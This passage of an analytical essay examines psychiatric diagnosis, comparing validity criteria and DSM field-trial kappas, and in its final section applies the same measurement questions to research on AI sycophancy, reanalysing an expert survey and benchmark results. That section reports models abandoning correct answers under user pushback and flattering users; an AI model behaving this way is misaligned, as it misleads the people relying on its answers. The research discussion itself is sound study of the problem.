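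Andreasen has long experience, but she offers no measurements of how clinicians took histories before and after 1980. The decline is also harder to judge because, as she acknowledges, psychoanalysts had already neglected symptoms, and careful description survived in only a few departments. The manual may have weakened the tradition in those departments while giving psychiatrists elsewhere a reason to ask about symptoms at all.

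Clinicians also may not follow the lists closely. In *Making Sense of a World Where Most Psychiatric Diagnoses Are False*, published in Psychiatry at the Margins, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab says that clinicians work from mental pictures of typical cases, and that the best clinicians go well beyond the official categories. This answers Andreasen where skilled clinicians are concerned, but it does little to address her worry about students, who have to learn the typical cases from somewhere.

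### The St. Louis group's tests of validity

The psychiatrists who introduced the checklists did not think agreement was enough. Two years before the Feighner criteria appeared, *Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970) described five kinds of evidence, now called validators, that could show whether a diagnosis marked a real illness. The table lists the five beside problems that Scientific American and Psychiatry at the Margins' *Psychiatric Diagnosis and the Endgame of Validity* report for the manual's categories.

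| Evidence | What a researcher checks | Problems that later appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical description | Whether patients have similar symptoms, backgrounds and triggers | People with the same diagnosis may share few symptoms |
| Laboratory studies | Whether tests, scans or post-mortems distinguish the patients | No widely validated test for any common mental illness |
| Delimitation from other disorders | Whether rules can exclude patients who have a different illness | Many patients meet the criteria for several disorders |
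| Follow-up studies | Whether patients keep the diagnosis and have a similar outcome | Diagnoses often change, for example from anxiety in childhood to depression later |
| Family studies | Whether close relatives tend to have the same disorder | Relatives often have different disorders |

Robins and Guze tried the method on schizophrenia. Some patients with that diagnosis recovered well and others did not. Follow-up and family studies persuaded Robins and Guze that the patients who recovered well had a different illness rather than a mild form of schizophrenia. Their conclusion later supported the separate category of schizophreniform disorder in DSM-III. They had used evidence from outside a checklist to divide an accepted diagnosis, which is how defenders of operational criteria hoped psychiatry would advance.

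Kendell and Jablensky point out that Robins and Guze assumed mental disorders are separate things and asked only where one ended and the next began. Robins and Guze wrote that a higher rate of the same disorder among patients' close relatives "strongly indicates that one is dealing with a valid entity." But relatives also resemble each other on traits that vary smoothly across the population, so this finding doesn't by itself show that a disorder is a separate thing.

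A diagnosis can pass family and follow-up studies without picking out a distinct group. Suppose doctors diagnosed "tallness" in the tallest tenth of adults of each sex. If heights follow a bell curve, and the heights of a parent and a grown child have a correlation of 0.5, then about 32% of the children of a tall parent would be tall themselves, compared with about 8% of the children of other parents. The diagnosis would easily pass a family study, and it would pass a follow-up study because tall adults stay tall. Yet no gap separates tall people from everyone else, and doctors could have put the cut-off anywhere.

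Kendell and Jablensky therefore look for a "zone of rarity", a range between two conditions where few patients fall. By 2003, most attempts to find one between related disorders, or between depression and normality, had failed. They leave open the possibility that boundaries exist, because few researchers had done the right kind of study and some statistical work did separate schizophrenia from other conditions. But if a disorder has no natural boundary, psychiatrists cannot find one by improving the criteria. Robins and Guze had assumed that natural boundaries existed, so when their predictions of outcome proved imperfect, they took this as a sign that the criteria needed more work.

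### Did reliability have to displace validity?

Nassir Ghaemi, a psychiatrist, and Mark Ruffalo have recently argued that psychiatry should return to the St. Louis group's standard. In *Diagnostic Validators and the Question of What Really Exists*, published in Psychiatric Times, they describe a disagreement that arose while DSM-III was being written. The St. Louis psychiatrists held that reliability was meaningless without validity, while Spitzer and others wanted to establish reliability first. Ghaemi and Ruffalo say the field then "largely stopped at that step". As evidence, they note that the criteria for major depression and several other disorders have hardly changed since 1980.

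This history supports their claim that neglecting validity was a choice. A researcher who uses a written rule can still follow patients for ten years or interview their relatives, and she needs some rule to decide whom to follow. But criteria make it easier to stop before testing validity, because two psychiatrists can measure their agreement in an afternoon, while a follow-up study may take a decade.

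Ghaemi and Ruffalo are less convincing when they estimate how many diagnoses are invalid. In Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026), they claim that the Research Diagnostic Criteria identified 14 valid diagnoses, which DSM-III expanded to 292. They conclude that the other 278, or 95%, were invalid. But a diagnosis that nobody has tested may still turn out to be valid. The figure of 14 is also doubtful, because it belongs to the earlier Feighner criteria and includes homosexuality, which Ghaemi and Ruffalo themselves use as an example of a false diagnosis.

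The St. Louis group did not always meet its own standard. Justman found that homosexuality failed the group's tests of validity. Those tests can show at most that the people with a diagnosis form a distinct group. Left-handed people are easy to identify, usually stay left-handed and often have left-handed relatives, but they are not ill. Even if follow-up and family studies had shown gay people to be as distinct a group, psychiatrists would have needed a further reason to call them disordered, such as evidence that being gay was in itself harmful.

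### Signs of a disorder and the disorder itself

Kenneth Kendler, a psychiatric geneticist who extended Robins and Guze's list of validators, thinks psychiatrists go wrong when they treat meeting the criteria for a disorder as the same thing as having it. He distinguishes criteria that point to a condition from criteria that constitute it. A positive test points to pregnancy, but a woman can test negative and still be pregnant. Exceeding the speed limit, by contrast, constitutes speeding, so a driver who did not exceed it was not speeding. Kendler holds that the criteria for depression resemble the pregnancy test.

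This is a good answer to the complaint that clinicians ignore whatever the checklist leaves out. If the eight symptoms are only convenient signs of depression, a patient's other experiences may be just as much a part of it, and a clinician has good reason to ask about them. The distinction also explains how criteria can be mistaken. If depression simply were a low mood and five of eight symptoms, the list could not pick out the wrong people, because anyone who met it would be depressed by definition.

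But Kendler's distinction does not show that the criteria point to a single condition. A pregnancy test is useful because doctors can check by other means whether a woman is pregnant and count the test's mistakes. They have no such check for most mental disorders, which is the difficulty Hyman describes. If the patients who meet the criteria for depression have several unrelated illnesses, a psychiatrist may understand that the criteria are only signs and still look for a single disorder that does not exist.

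Researchers who write rules for classifying models have to make the same choice. A researcher who calls a model sycophantic if it abandons three of ten correct answers may mean only that by the word. Her claim is then easy to check, but it covers only that test. If she means that the model has a general tendency to please users, the score is a sign of that tendency, and she needs other evidence that it exists.

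### Useful diagnoses that may not be valid

Kendell and Jablensky accept much of the criticism but deny that psychiatrists should give up their diagnoses. They distinguish a diagnosis's validity from its utility, and define validity more strictly than most writers do. A category defined by its symptoms is valid only if a zone of rarity, where few people have intermediate symptoms, separates it from its neighbours and from normality. If a category is defined by something more basic, such as the extra chromosome in Down's syndrome, that feature must clearly distinguish it from similar conditions. By this standard, most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia, have not been shown to be valid.

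A diagnosis has utility if it gives substantial information about a patient's likely future or response to treatment, or leads to testable claims about causes and social circumstances. Unlike validity as Kendell and Jablensky define it, utility comes in degrees and depends on who is using the diagnosis. A diagnosis of schizophrenia may help a psychiatrist choose a treatment but be of little use to a geneticist. Kendell and Jablensky report that the 1994 definition of schizophrenia predicts outcome well, while a much broader one is better for studying what runs in families. The 1994 definition predicts outcome well partly because it requires a long illness, and so selects patients who are likely to stay ill.

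Some of the dispute is over what "valid" means. Spitzer defined validity as a kind of usefulness, which Kendell and Jablensky would call utility. So a defender who calls depression a valid diagnosis and a critic who disagrees may still accept all the same research findings.

The distinction gives clinicians a sound reason to keep a diagnosis that has no natural boundary, as doctors do with high blood pressure, which shades into normal blood pressure. It gives less support to research built on the official categories, and Kendell and Jablensky do not use it to defend such research. They recommend precise definitions of syndromes for most clinical trials. But like Hyman, they want researchers who study causes to be free to group people differently, for example by a single symptom or an abnormal result on a cognitive test.

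Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that usefulness is too low a standard, because psychiatrists once found it useful to regard homosexuality as an illness. The example is only partly fair to Kendell and Jablensky, who require a diagnosis to give real information about outcome or treatment, and convenience to doctors is not enough to meet that requirement. But a label can be informative without marking an illness. Being over 80 is not a disease, for example, yet a doctor can predict a good deal about a patient's future from it.

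Some philosophers would give utility a still larger role, because validators often conflict. A diagnosis might predict the course of an illness well but match no particular pattern of genes. According to Psychiatry at the Margins, the DSM-5 committee lists 11 validators and marks several as high priority, but psychiatrists have no agreed method for weighing them against each other. Miriam Solomon proposes openly counting every kind of usefulness, including the avoidance of harm. Zautra (2024), in *Psychiatry’s New Validity Crisis*, adds that the newer alternatives to the DSM each have their own standard of validity. He recommends comparing them for now by how well they predict outcomes such as the course of an illness and response to treatment. Researchers would then have a common test, but would still have to decide which predictions matter most.

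### Can psychiatrists do without hidden diseases?

Instrumentalists go further than Kendell and Jablensky. They treat scientific concepts as tools for prediction and do not ask whether the things named are real. Kendler applied this view to psychiatry in 2022. Nobody observes schizophrenia itself, only the symptoms and course that psychiatrists attribute to it, so an instrumentalist asks whether the diagnosis predicts what psychiatrists want it to. *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* summarises Frances's milder position. He thinks the manual's categories are constructs and do not correspond to real diseases, but that mental illness is real and better science should describe it more accurately.

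The wording of the manual fits these views fairly well. In *Antirealism Will Not Save the DSM From Empirical Inadequacy*, published in Psychiatry at the Margins, Aftab quotes the current edition's statement that it does not assume each disorder is "a completely discrete entity". On his reading, the manual needs to claim only that unspecified processes produce recognisable groups of symptoms, and that these groups differ in features such as course and family history. It is therefore a misreading to say that the manual itself asserts the existence of 200 or more separate diseases.

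The disclaimer has had limited effect on readers. The fourth edition contained almost the same sentence, and Kendell and Jablensky observed that an official name with a precise, complex definition encourages people to treat the category as a real entity anyway. Instrumentalism doesn't excuse a category that predicts badly, because someone who calls a diagnosis a useful fiction still has to show that it is useful. Aftab compares Newton's absolute space with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. Neither exists, but engineers can still get accurate answers by assuming absolute space, while nobody now has a use for phlogiston.

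Instrumentalism also doesn't resolve Hyman's main worry, because the criteria can restrict what researchers find even if nobody believes that the categories are real diseases. A geneticist may regard "schizophrenia" as just a convenient label, but if she recruits only patients who meet its criteria, she will not see that some of them share a cause with patients diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

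## Whether checklists raised agreement among psychiatrists

In the years after 1980, many psychiatrists and psychologists believed that DSM-III had made diagnosis reliable. Klerman wrote in 1984 that "in principle, the reliability problem has been solved", and even some of the manual's critics agreed. Kirk and Kutchins (1994), in *The Myth of the Reliability of DSM*, compared such statements with the published figures and concluded that diagnostic agreement was much the same as 30 years earlier, but the figures can't fully support either view.

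### Agreement before DSM-III

The usual baseline comes from a 1974 paper in which Spitzer and Fleiss recalculated the results of six earlier studies as kappas. According to Kirk and Kutchins, the kappas for 18 diagnostic categories ranged from 0.10 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.52. Spitzer and Fleiss called reliability satisfactory for only three categories: mental deficiency, organic brain syndrome and alcoholism. They rated it no better than fair for psychosis and schizophrenia, and poor for everything else.

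In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (1962), Beck, Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients separately. The two psychiatrists gave the same specific diagnosis 54% of the time. When both said they were certain, they agreed 81% of the time, so they had some sense of which diagnoses were doubtful.

The evidence on how well psychiatrists agreed before checklists is weaker than its later fame suggests. Beck reviewed the earlier studies in the first part of *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* and found them all inconclusive because of problems with their methods. He wanted researchers to vary the psychiatrists' experience, the time between interviews, the use of outside information and the fineness of the categories, to see how much each affected agreement. Recalculating the results as kappas could not correct for differences between studies in these factors.

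### The DSM-III field trials

While preparing DSM-III, its developers asked clinicians around the country to pair up with a colleague, diagnose several patients independently using the draft manual, and send in the results. Spitzer, Forman and Nee (1979) reported on the first 281 adults in *DSM-III field trials*. In some pairs, both clinicians based their diagnoses on an interview that one of them conducted, while in others each clinician interviewed the patient separately.

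| Overall kappa, first phase | Same interview | Separate interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Axis I (most mental disorders) | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Axis II (personality and specific developmental disorders) | 0.61 | 0.54 |

Separate interviews are closer to ordinary practice, where a second psychiatrist asks her own questions. On Axis I, kappa for separate interviews was 0.14 above the 1974 mean. But having both clinicians judge the same interview raised kappa by 0.12 with no change in the criteria, so a difference in study design could account for most of a gap that size.

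Spitzer, Forman and Nee wrote cautiously that the improvement "may be due to" changes in the classification, the separation of the two axes, the systematic descriptions of disorders, and the criteria. The manual's introduction made the stronger claim of "far greater reliability" than psychiatrists had achieved with DSM-II, and an appendix called the results for schizophrenia and major mood disorders particularly encouraging.

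That appendix, published in 1980, also covered a second phase of the trials. Kirk and Kutchins found that average kappas were lower in the second phase in three of the four comparisons they could make. Kappas were lower again in a related study where clinicians diagnosed patients from written case summaries. This is surprising, because clinicians who read the same summary have the same information. The summaries may have left out details that an interviewer would have asked about. Agreement may also have been unusually easy to reach in the live trials, because colleagues who work together tend to share diagnostic habits and the clinicians chose which patients to include.

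### What Kirk and Kutchins found wrong

Some of their objections concern how the trials produced such high numbers. The developers let clinicians choose their own partners and trusted them not to share their diagnoses. Many diagnoses also had very few patients. Of the 13 Axis I kappas for children in the first phase, six were a perfect 1.0. Three of those six were based on one patient each, one on two patients, and two on four patients each. If only one child in a trial has a certain disorder, kappa is 1 when both clinicians diagnose it and 0 when one of them misses it, so a kappa based on one patient is almost no evidence of reliability.

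The developers also scored agreement on broad classes of disorder. If one clinician diagnosed a paranoid personality disorder and the other a narcissistic one, they counted as agreeing that the patient had a personality disorder. Suppose two clinicians find personality disorders in the same 20 patients out of 100, but name the same specific disorder in only ten of them. Kappa for the class is 1.0, although the clinicians disagree about which disorder half of those patients have. This is a strong objection to any claim that DSM-III's specific diagnoses were reliable, but a weaker one to the comparison with 1974, because Spitzer and Fleiss had also used some broad categories, such as psychosis.

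Kirk and Kutchins add that no study ever compared DSM-III directly with an earlier edition. This is true of the field trials, which had no comparison group using DSM-II, but Cantwell, Mattison and colleagues did make a direct comparison in *A Comparison of DSM-II and DSM-III*. They had raters diagnose 24 case histories of children and adolescents and compare the two manuals. The raters consistently found DSM-III more useful, but clinicians can prefer a manual without agreeing more often when they use it, and 24 young patients could not settle the matter for adult psychiatry.

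### Trained interviewers and a fixed interview

By the late 1980s researchers also had the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM (SCID), which tells the interviewer what to ask. Williams, Gibbon and colleagues, including Spitzer, tested it in 1992 with DSM-III-R, the 1987 revision of the manual. Kirk and Kutchins describe the study as about the best that anyone could have run. Experienced clinicians at six sites in the United States and one in Germany received several rounds of training. They sent recorded practice interviews to the project's headquarters for comment. Pairs of them then interviewed 592 people.

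| Group | People | Range of kappas | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients | 390 | 0.40 to 0.86 | 0.61 |
| People who were not psychiatric patients | 202 | 0.19 to 0.59 | 0.37 |

The figure for patients is slightly below the 0.66 from the DSM-III trials, even though clinicians in those trials used their usual interviews and had far less training. Structured interviews and training are unlikely to have reduced agreement. More likely, the DSM-III figure was too high because the trials used broad diagnostic classes and let clinicians choose their patients.

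Kirk and Kutchins also compare the 1992 kappas with those from 1974 and conclude that reliability "appears to have improved very little in three decades." But this comparison has the same fault as the one they criticise, because it treats studies of different people as if only the manual had changed. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the 1992 team planned to select people so that every diagnosis in the interview was represented, with at least 20 people for each where possible, rather than take patients as they came. Such a sample includes many disorders that an ordinary clinic would rarely see.

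Kappa can change a great deal with how common a disorder is in the group, even if the interviewers are equally skilled. Suppose two interviewers each detect a disorder in 85% of the people who have it, wrongly find it in 5% of those who do not, and make their mistakes independently. Their kappa would be 0.65 in a group where 30% of people have the disorder and 0.37 in a group where 5% do. These figures are close to the two averages from 1992, so the low result outside psychiatric clinics does not show that the interviewers did worse there.

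Kappa can also fall when a diagnosis becomes more common in the sample. Langenbucher, Labouvie and Morgenstern (1996), in *Measuring Diagnostic Agreement*, gave a structured interview to 370 people who used alcohol or drugs, then applied both the DSM-III and DSM-IV rules for dependence to the same answers. Kappa here measures agreement between two sets of rules, but it works the same way as it does for two clinicians. For opiates, kappa was 0.90 in the whole sample and 0.73 among people who met at least one DSM-IV criterion for dependence. For alcohol, the same restriction cut it from 0.65 to 0.44. The restriction made dependence more common but lowered kappa because it removed the easy cases, people who counted as unaffected under both sets of rules.

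To compare an old kappa with a new one, readers therefore need to know how many people in each sample were ill and also how many were hard to classify. Without the second number, the rise from 0.52 to 0.61 is poor evidence either that agreement improved or that it stayed the same.

### The DSM-5 field trials

The 2013 edition's trials were closer to ordinary practice and better protected against the faults of the DSM-III trials. Researchers recruited patients at 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013) explains that they sampled by group so that less common disorders would have enough patients for a precise estimate. Two randomly assigned clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, without knowing any earlier diagnosis. The clinicians used their normal interview style and then recorded the criteria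 on a computerised checklist. An editorial, *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, points out that no earlier DSM trial had combined these safeguards with a statistical plan fixed in advance.

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* gives the kappas. They are easier to interpret with a formula from Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues (2012), in *DSM-5: How Reliable Is Reliable Enough?*. If P is the share of patients with a diagnosis, the chance that a second clinician makes the diagnosis after the first has made it is

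kappa + P × (1 − kappa)

If the first clinician has not made the diagnosis, the chance that the second does is P × (1 − kappa). The last two columns of the table show the results of these formulas for the four diagnoses, using the average share of patients across the sites that studied each one.

| Diagnosis (adults) | Kappa | 95% interval | Second clinician diagnoses it if the first did | Second clinician diagnoses it if the first did not |
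|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.59–0.75 | 82% | 15% |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34–0.59 | 60% | 14% |
| Major depression | 0.28 | 0.20–0.35 | 50% | 22% |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02–0.36 | 36% | 16% |

When one clinician diagnosed depression, the other agreed only about half the time. DSM-5 had kept DSM-IV's criteria for depression, so new wording did not cause the disagreement. For generalized anxiety, the researchers applied both the old criteria and the proposed ones and found about the same reliability. The DSM-IV trials had not revealed the problem. They had used selected patients and structured interviews, and in many of the reliability tests two clinicians watched the same recording.

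Clinicians using the same criteria also agreed much more in some hospitals than in others. Kappa for bipolar I disorder was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio. For borderline personality disorder it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. The 95% confidence intervals for these pairs do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Kappa evidently depends on the clinicians and patients as well as on the criteria.

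*Part II* attributes much of the disagreement over depression and anxiety to patients who meet the criteria for several disorders at once. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, low mood, constant worry and a drinking problem. One clinician records PTSD, depression, generalized anxiety and alcohol use disorder. Another decides that PTSD accounts for all of it, so they agree on PTSD but disagree on the other three. The Houston figures fit this pattern, with a kappa of 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression in the same group of patients.

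If this explanation is right, part of DSM-III's apparent success came from a rule that later editions relaxed. DSM-III ranked disorders so that a more severe diagnosis ruled out a lesser one, which gave clinicians fewer chances to disagree about second and third diagnoses. Such a rule can raise kappa, but it also leaves useful information out of patients' records, which is why psychiatrists gave up much of the ranking.

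### Separating criteria from interviews and training

A fixed interview seems to greatly improve reliability for the diagnoses that did worst in 2013. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020) gave 60 people the same standardised interview twice, using the DSM-5 criteria. Kappa was 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalized anxiety disorder, against 0.28 and 0.20 in the field trials. A correction published the same year changed the text describing the results, but the counts in its table produce these two kappas.

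The interview probably explains much of the gap, since the criteria were essentially the same in both cases. But the people interviewed also differed, and the German team asked about disorders at any point in a person's life. A standardised interview leaves the interviewer little to decide, so a high kappa mainly shows that people give the same answers when asked the same questions twice.

Structured interviews seem to raise agreement less for PTSD. *Psychometric properties of the German version of the clinician-administered PTSD scale* reports a kappa of 0.70 for 87 people who had the same structured interview twice in routine clinical settings. That is almost the same as the 0.67 that clinicians using DSM-5 reached with their own interviews. Perhaps this is because clinicians already ask similar questions about trauma without a script.

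Measured agreement is also inflated when two clinicians judge the same interview. In *The Italian ICD-11 field trial*, which tested the World Health Organization's guidelines this way, kappa was 0.85 for schizophrenia and 0.79 for schizoaffective disorder. The DSM-5 trials used separate interviews and got 0.46 and 0.50. The manuals and patients differed too, but a reader who saw only the kappas might conclude that the Italian clinicians had far better definitions.

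The effect of training is harder to isolate, because most studies that train their interviewers also give them a script. Segal, Hersen and colleagues (1993) warned that researchers could not assume the SCID would be reliable in a new population, and they treated the interviewers' level of training as a separate question. A busy clinic could not come close to providing the monthly conference calls and reviews of recorded interviews that the 1992 team had.

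Ordinary clinicians work without most of these aids. Psychiatric Times' *Inter-Rater Reliability in Psychiatric Diagnosis* (2012) describes clinicians who ask about only some of the criteria, run short of time, or lack records that another clinician has seen. Some structured interviews take too long for everyday use. Insurers' payment rules and drug marketing can also affect which diagnosis a clinician records. Even the DSM-5 trials took place in academic centres, with a checklist on the screen, so agreement may well be lower in an average clinic.

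### How high should kappa be?

Before the DSM-5 results were out, Kraemer and colleagues published standards for judging them. A kappa above 0.8 would be "almost miraculous", and one between 0.6 and 0.8 would be "cause for celebration". A realistic goal was 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They argued that psychiatry should not expect to do better than the rest of medicine. When two doctors separately check for anaemia by inspecting the lining of the eyelid, kappa is between 0.36 and 0.60. For findings from pelvic examinations, it can be as low as 0.07.

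Allen Frances replied within days, in a commentary titled *Two Fallacies Invalidate The DSM 5 Field Trials*. He wrote that psychiatrists had traditionally called a kappa good above 0.8, fair above 0.6 and poor below that, and he accused Kraemer and colleagues of lowering the standard to prepare readers for bad news. Another reply in Psychiatric Times argued that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 meant going back more than 30 years, to the days of DSM-II. The medical comparisons were also questionable. One was a study of children's skin infections, and the doctors who ran it had called their own kappas of 0.39 to 0.43 poor.

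Kraemer, a statistician on the DSM-5 task force, told Psychiatric News that earlier testing methods had "likely produced inflated results" (*DSM-5 Emphasizes Diagnostic Reliability*, 2012). This is a good reason not to read the low DSM-5 figures as a decline since 1980. But the same inflation, if it occurred, would also weaken the evidence that DSM-III improved on what came before.

When they published the results, the researchers used a slightly different scale, on which 0.2 to 0.4 was "questionable" and 0.4 to 0.6 was "good". The table applies four scales to the same results. One is a 1977 scale by the statistician J. R. Landis and a colleague, which Psychiatric News describes as still generally accepted.

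| Diagnosis and kappa | Landis, 1977 | Frances, 2012 | Kraemer and colleagues, 2012 | DSM-5 trials, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, 0.67 | substantial | fair | cause for celebration | very good |
| Schizophrenia, 0.46 | moderate | poor | realistic goal | good |
| Depression, 0.28 | fair | poor | acceptable | questionable |
| Generalized anxiety, 0.20 | weak | poor | acceptable | questionable |

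The researchers had precise enough results for 23 diagnoses in adults and children. On their own scale, agreement was good or very good for 14 of these, and David Kupfer, who chaired the task force, told Psychiatric News (2012) that "most diagnoses" had reached that level. On Frances's scale, agreement was fair for five and poor for the other 18. Both summaries are accurate, so a reader who saw only the adjectives could think the trials had gone very well or very badly.

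The labels for a given level of agreement had changed once before. Kirk and Kutchins point out that Spitzer and Fleiss were free to choose their own labels in 1974. They could have reported that psychiatrists did better than chance in every category of every study, but they called most of the results poor. Kirk and Kutchins put the average kappa of the categories rated "only satisfactory" at about 0.7. By that standard, the 0.66 from the DSM-III trials was no better than satisfactory, but two members of the DSM-III team and a colleague later described the reliability of the manual's major classes as "extremely good".

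No single cut-off would settle the dispute, because how much agreement is acceptable depends on the decision at stake. If 5% of patients have a disorder and kappa is 0.2, then by Kraemer's formula a second clinician would confirm 24% of the first clinician's diagnoses and would diagnose 4% of the other patients. Patients with a first diagnosis are therefore six times as likely as the others to get a second, which could help a researcher who is looking for people to study further. But a patient about to start a drug with serious side effects would want to know that about three in four second opinions would disagree with the diagnosis.

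### How much of the improvement is established

Clinicians can agree fairly well on many diagnoses when they have written criteria, a structured interview and careful training. The 1992 average of 0.61 for patients is good evidence of this, and the German results suggest that fixed questions can raise agreement on depression further. Nobody has shown how much of this agreement comes from the criteria.

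The developers could have tested whether checklists raised agreement by recording a few hundred interviews, randomly assigning clinicians to diagnose them with DSM-II or DSM-III, and comparing agreement in the two groups. Both groups would have seen the same patients, so only the manuals and the clinicians' familiarity with them would have differed. Without that experiment, the evidence is a rise in agreement from 0.52 in the 1974 reanalysis to 0.66 in the first DSM-III trial. The choice of patients and partners probably inflated the second figure, and the faults that Beck described could have made the first too high or too low.

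There is some indirect evidence that the criteria helped. Studies that Spitzer, Endicott and Robins cited in 1975 found better agreement with specified criteria, at least among researchers. According to Psychiatric Times, clinicians in a small 2007 survey blamed disagreement more on differences between individual clinicians than on the diagnostic system, in contrast to a similar study in 1962. This change would be expected if written criteria had reduced one source of disagreement and left the others, although the survey recorded opinions and did not measure agreement. The criteria therefore probably raised agreement moderately in research settings.

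Even a moderate gain in agreement remains unproven for ordinary clinics. In 1994 Kirk and Kutchins could find no multi-site study in which regular clinicians used any edition of the manual with high reliability. The DSM-5 trials did not provide that evidence, since agreement on two of the most common diagnoses was low even in academic centres. Beck found 54% agreement in 1962, and Boberg and colleagues found roughly 55% in 2026. These similar figures do not show that checklists achieved nothing, because Beck's psychiatrists met their patients while Boberg's doctors read about theirs, and the two groups chose from different lists of diagnoses.

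## Whether raters and tests agree on sycophancy and deception in models

Nearly all researchers who study sycophancy in language models think it is a serious problem, but they disagree about what it is. The best evidence comes from *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 70 papers and then asked 106 experts to judge examples.

### Eight kinds of behaviour with one name

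Ye and colleagues sorted the papers into eight cells by what the model defers to and how openly it does so. A model may defer to the user's position, either a checkable claim or an opinion, or to the user as a person, either their abilities or their feelings. It can do each openly, or through framing, omission and tone.

| What the model defers to | Open form | Papers | Subtle form | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
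| A checkable claim | contradicts a correct answer to match the user's error | 44 | carries on without correcting a false premise | 11 |
| An opinion | adopts the user's stance | 30 | selects evidence that favours the user's view | 16 |
| Abilities or character | praises or flatters the user | 12 | lowers its standards or shows deference | 1 |
| Feelings | endorses the user's feelings, warranted or not | 11 | holds back feedback that might upset the user | 5 |

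Some papers fall into several cells. Well over half of the papers studied models that openly give in on facts, and only one studied models that quietly lower their standards for a user. A report that a new model is "less sycophantic" may therefore mean only that it sticks to correct answers.

Two of the researchers assigned the papers to cells independently, and the main text calls their 88.3% agreement "substantial". That figure is not corrected for chance. Each coder made 560 yes-or-no decisions (70 papers times eight cells), and most answers were "no", since the final table contains only 130 assignments. Two coders who answered "no" that often would agree on about two-thirds of the decisions by chance. The appendix gives a kappa of 0.65, which corrects for chance and indicates respectable agreement, but weaker than 88.3% suggests.

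### What 106 experts agreed on

The experts had all written at least one paper on sycophancy or a related topic, and 47 had papers in the review. They rated 24 one-sentence descriptions of model behaviour from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Of the experts asked, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems.

The experts gave the highest average rating, 2.13, to a model that changes from a correct answer to an incorrect one after the user pushes back. Unwarranted praise scored 1.74, but leaving out feedback that might hurt the user's feelings scored only 0.39, and deferential language 0.21. On average, the experts rated open and subtle deference to the user's position about the same (1.13 and 1.20). For deference to the user as a person, they rated open forms at 1.15 and subtle ones at 0.14, which is close to neutral. The evidence for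 this difference is moderate. It was statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.027), but not when the researchers counted all negative ratings as zero (p = 0.108).

These averages hide a good deal of disagreement, which Ye and colleagues measured with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It does for ratings on a scale roughly what kappa does for yes-or-no labels:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + variance between raters of the same item)

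If the experts all agreed on each behaviour's score, all the variation would come from differences between behaviours, and the ICC would be 1. If an expert's rating had nothing to do with which behaviour she was reading about, the ICC would be 0. The ICC was 0.184 for a single expert and 0.960 for the average of all 106 experts.

Ye and colleagues argue that the gap between these two figures "is itself evidence of construct fragmentation", meaning that researchers use one word for several different things. But the gap follows from arithmetic alone. When raters make independent errors, averaging cancels many of them out, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives the result. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is

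k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 106 raters and r = 0.184, this is 19.5 / 20.3 = 0.960. Even if r were only 0.05, the reliability of the average would be 0.85. Suppose 106 people each lift 24 parcels and guess their weights. The average guess could be very good even if individual guesses were poor, and the poor guesses wouldn't show that people had different ideas of what weight is.

### Why 0.184 is probably too low

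The single-rater figure is informative, but the way the researchers prepared the data lowered it. Nine of the 24 descriptions were of behaviour they considered non-sycophantic, such as correcting an error in the user's input. They reversed the sign of these ratings before the analysis, so −2 became +2.

Reversing the signs hides differences that the experts saw. On average, they gave −1.10 to a model that corrects errors and +1.11 to one that reflects the user's interpretation without presenting other views. After the reversal both behaviours score about 1.1, as if the experts had found them equally sycophantic.

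The paper's published means and standard deviations are enough to estimate the reversal's effect. The average variance among experts who rated the same description is 2.41 with or without the reversal. The variance between descriptions is 0.54 with the reversal and 1.19 without it.

| Ratings used | ICC for one expert |
|---|---|
| All 24 descriptions, nine of them reversed | 0.54 / (0.54 + 2.41) = 0.18 |
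| All 24, as the experts gave them | 1.19 / (1.19 + 2.41) = 0.33 |
| Only the 15 that needed no reversal | 0.31 |

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from confusion about the rating scale rather than different views of sycophancy. Ratings for "corrects errors" had a standard deviation of 2.1. Some experts must have placed it on the sycophantic side, because the standard deviation could have been at most about 1.45 if all of them had rated it neutral or below. They more likely misread the scale than thought that a model flatters people by correcting them. Five participants told the researchers they had been unsure what the negative end meant.

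An ICC of about 0.3 is still low. About two-thirds of the variation comes from who is rating rather than what they are rating. But experts can agree on what the word means and still differ in how strictly they apply it. Researchers who work on the social side of AI gave higher ratings overall, which lowers the ICC even if they would put the behaviours in the same order as everyone else. The survey is therefore good evidence that experts use different thresholds, but weaker evidence that they have different concepts.

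This ICC also cannot be compared with the kappas from psychiatry's field trials, because the experts did not diagnose any particular model. Their task was closer to that of Feighner's group when it discussed whether constipation belonged on the list for depression.

### How Gemini came both first and last

According to Ye and colleagues, Google's model Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark called SycEval and the least sycophantic on another called ELEPHANT. The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks measure different behaviour.

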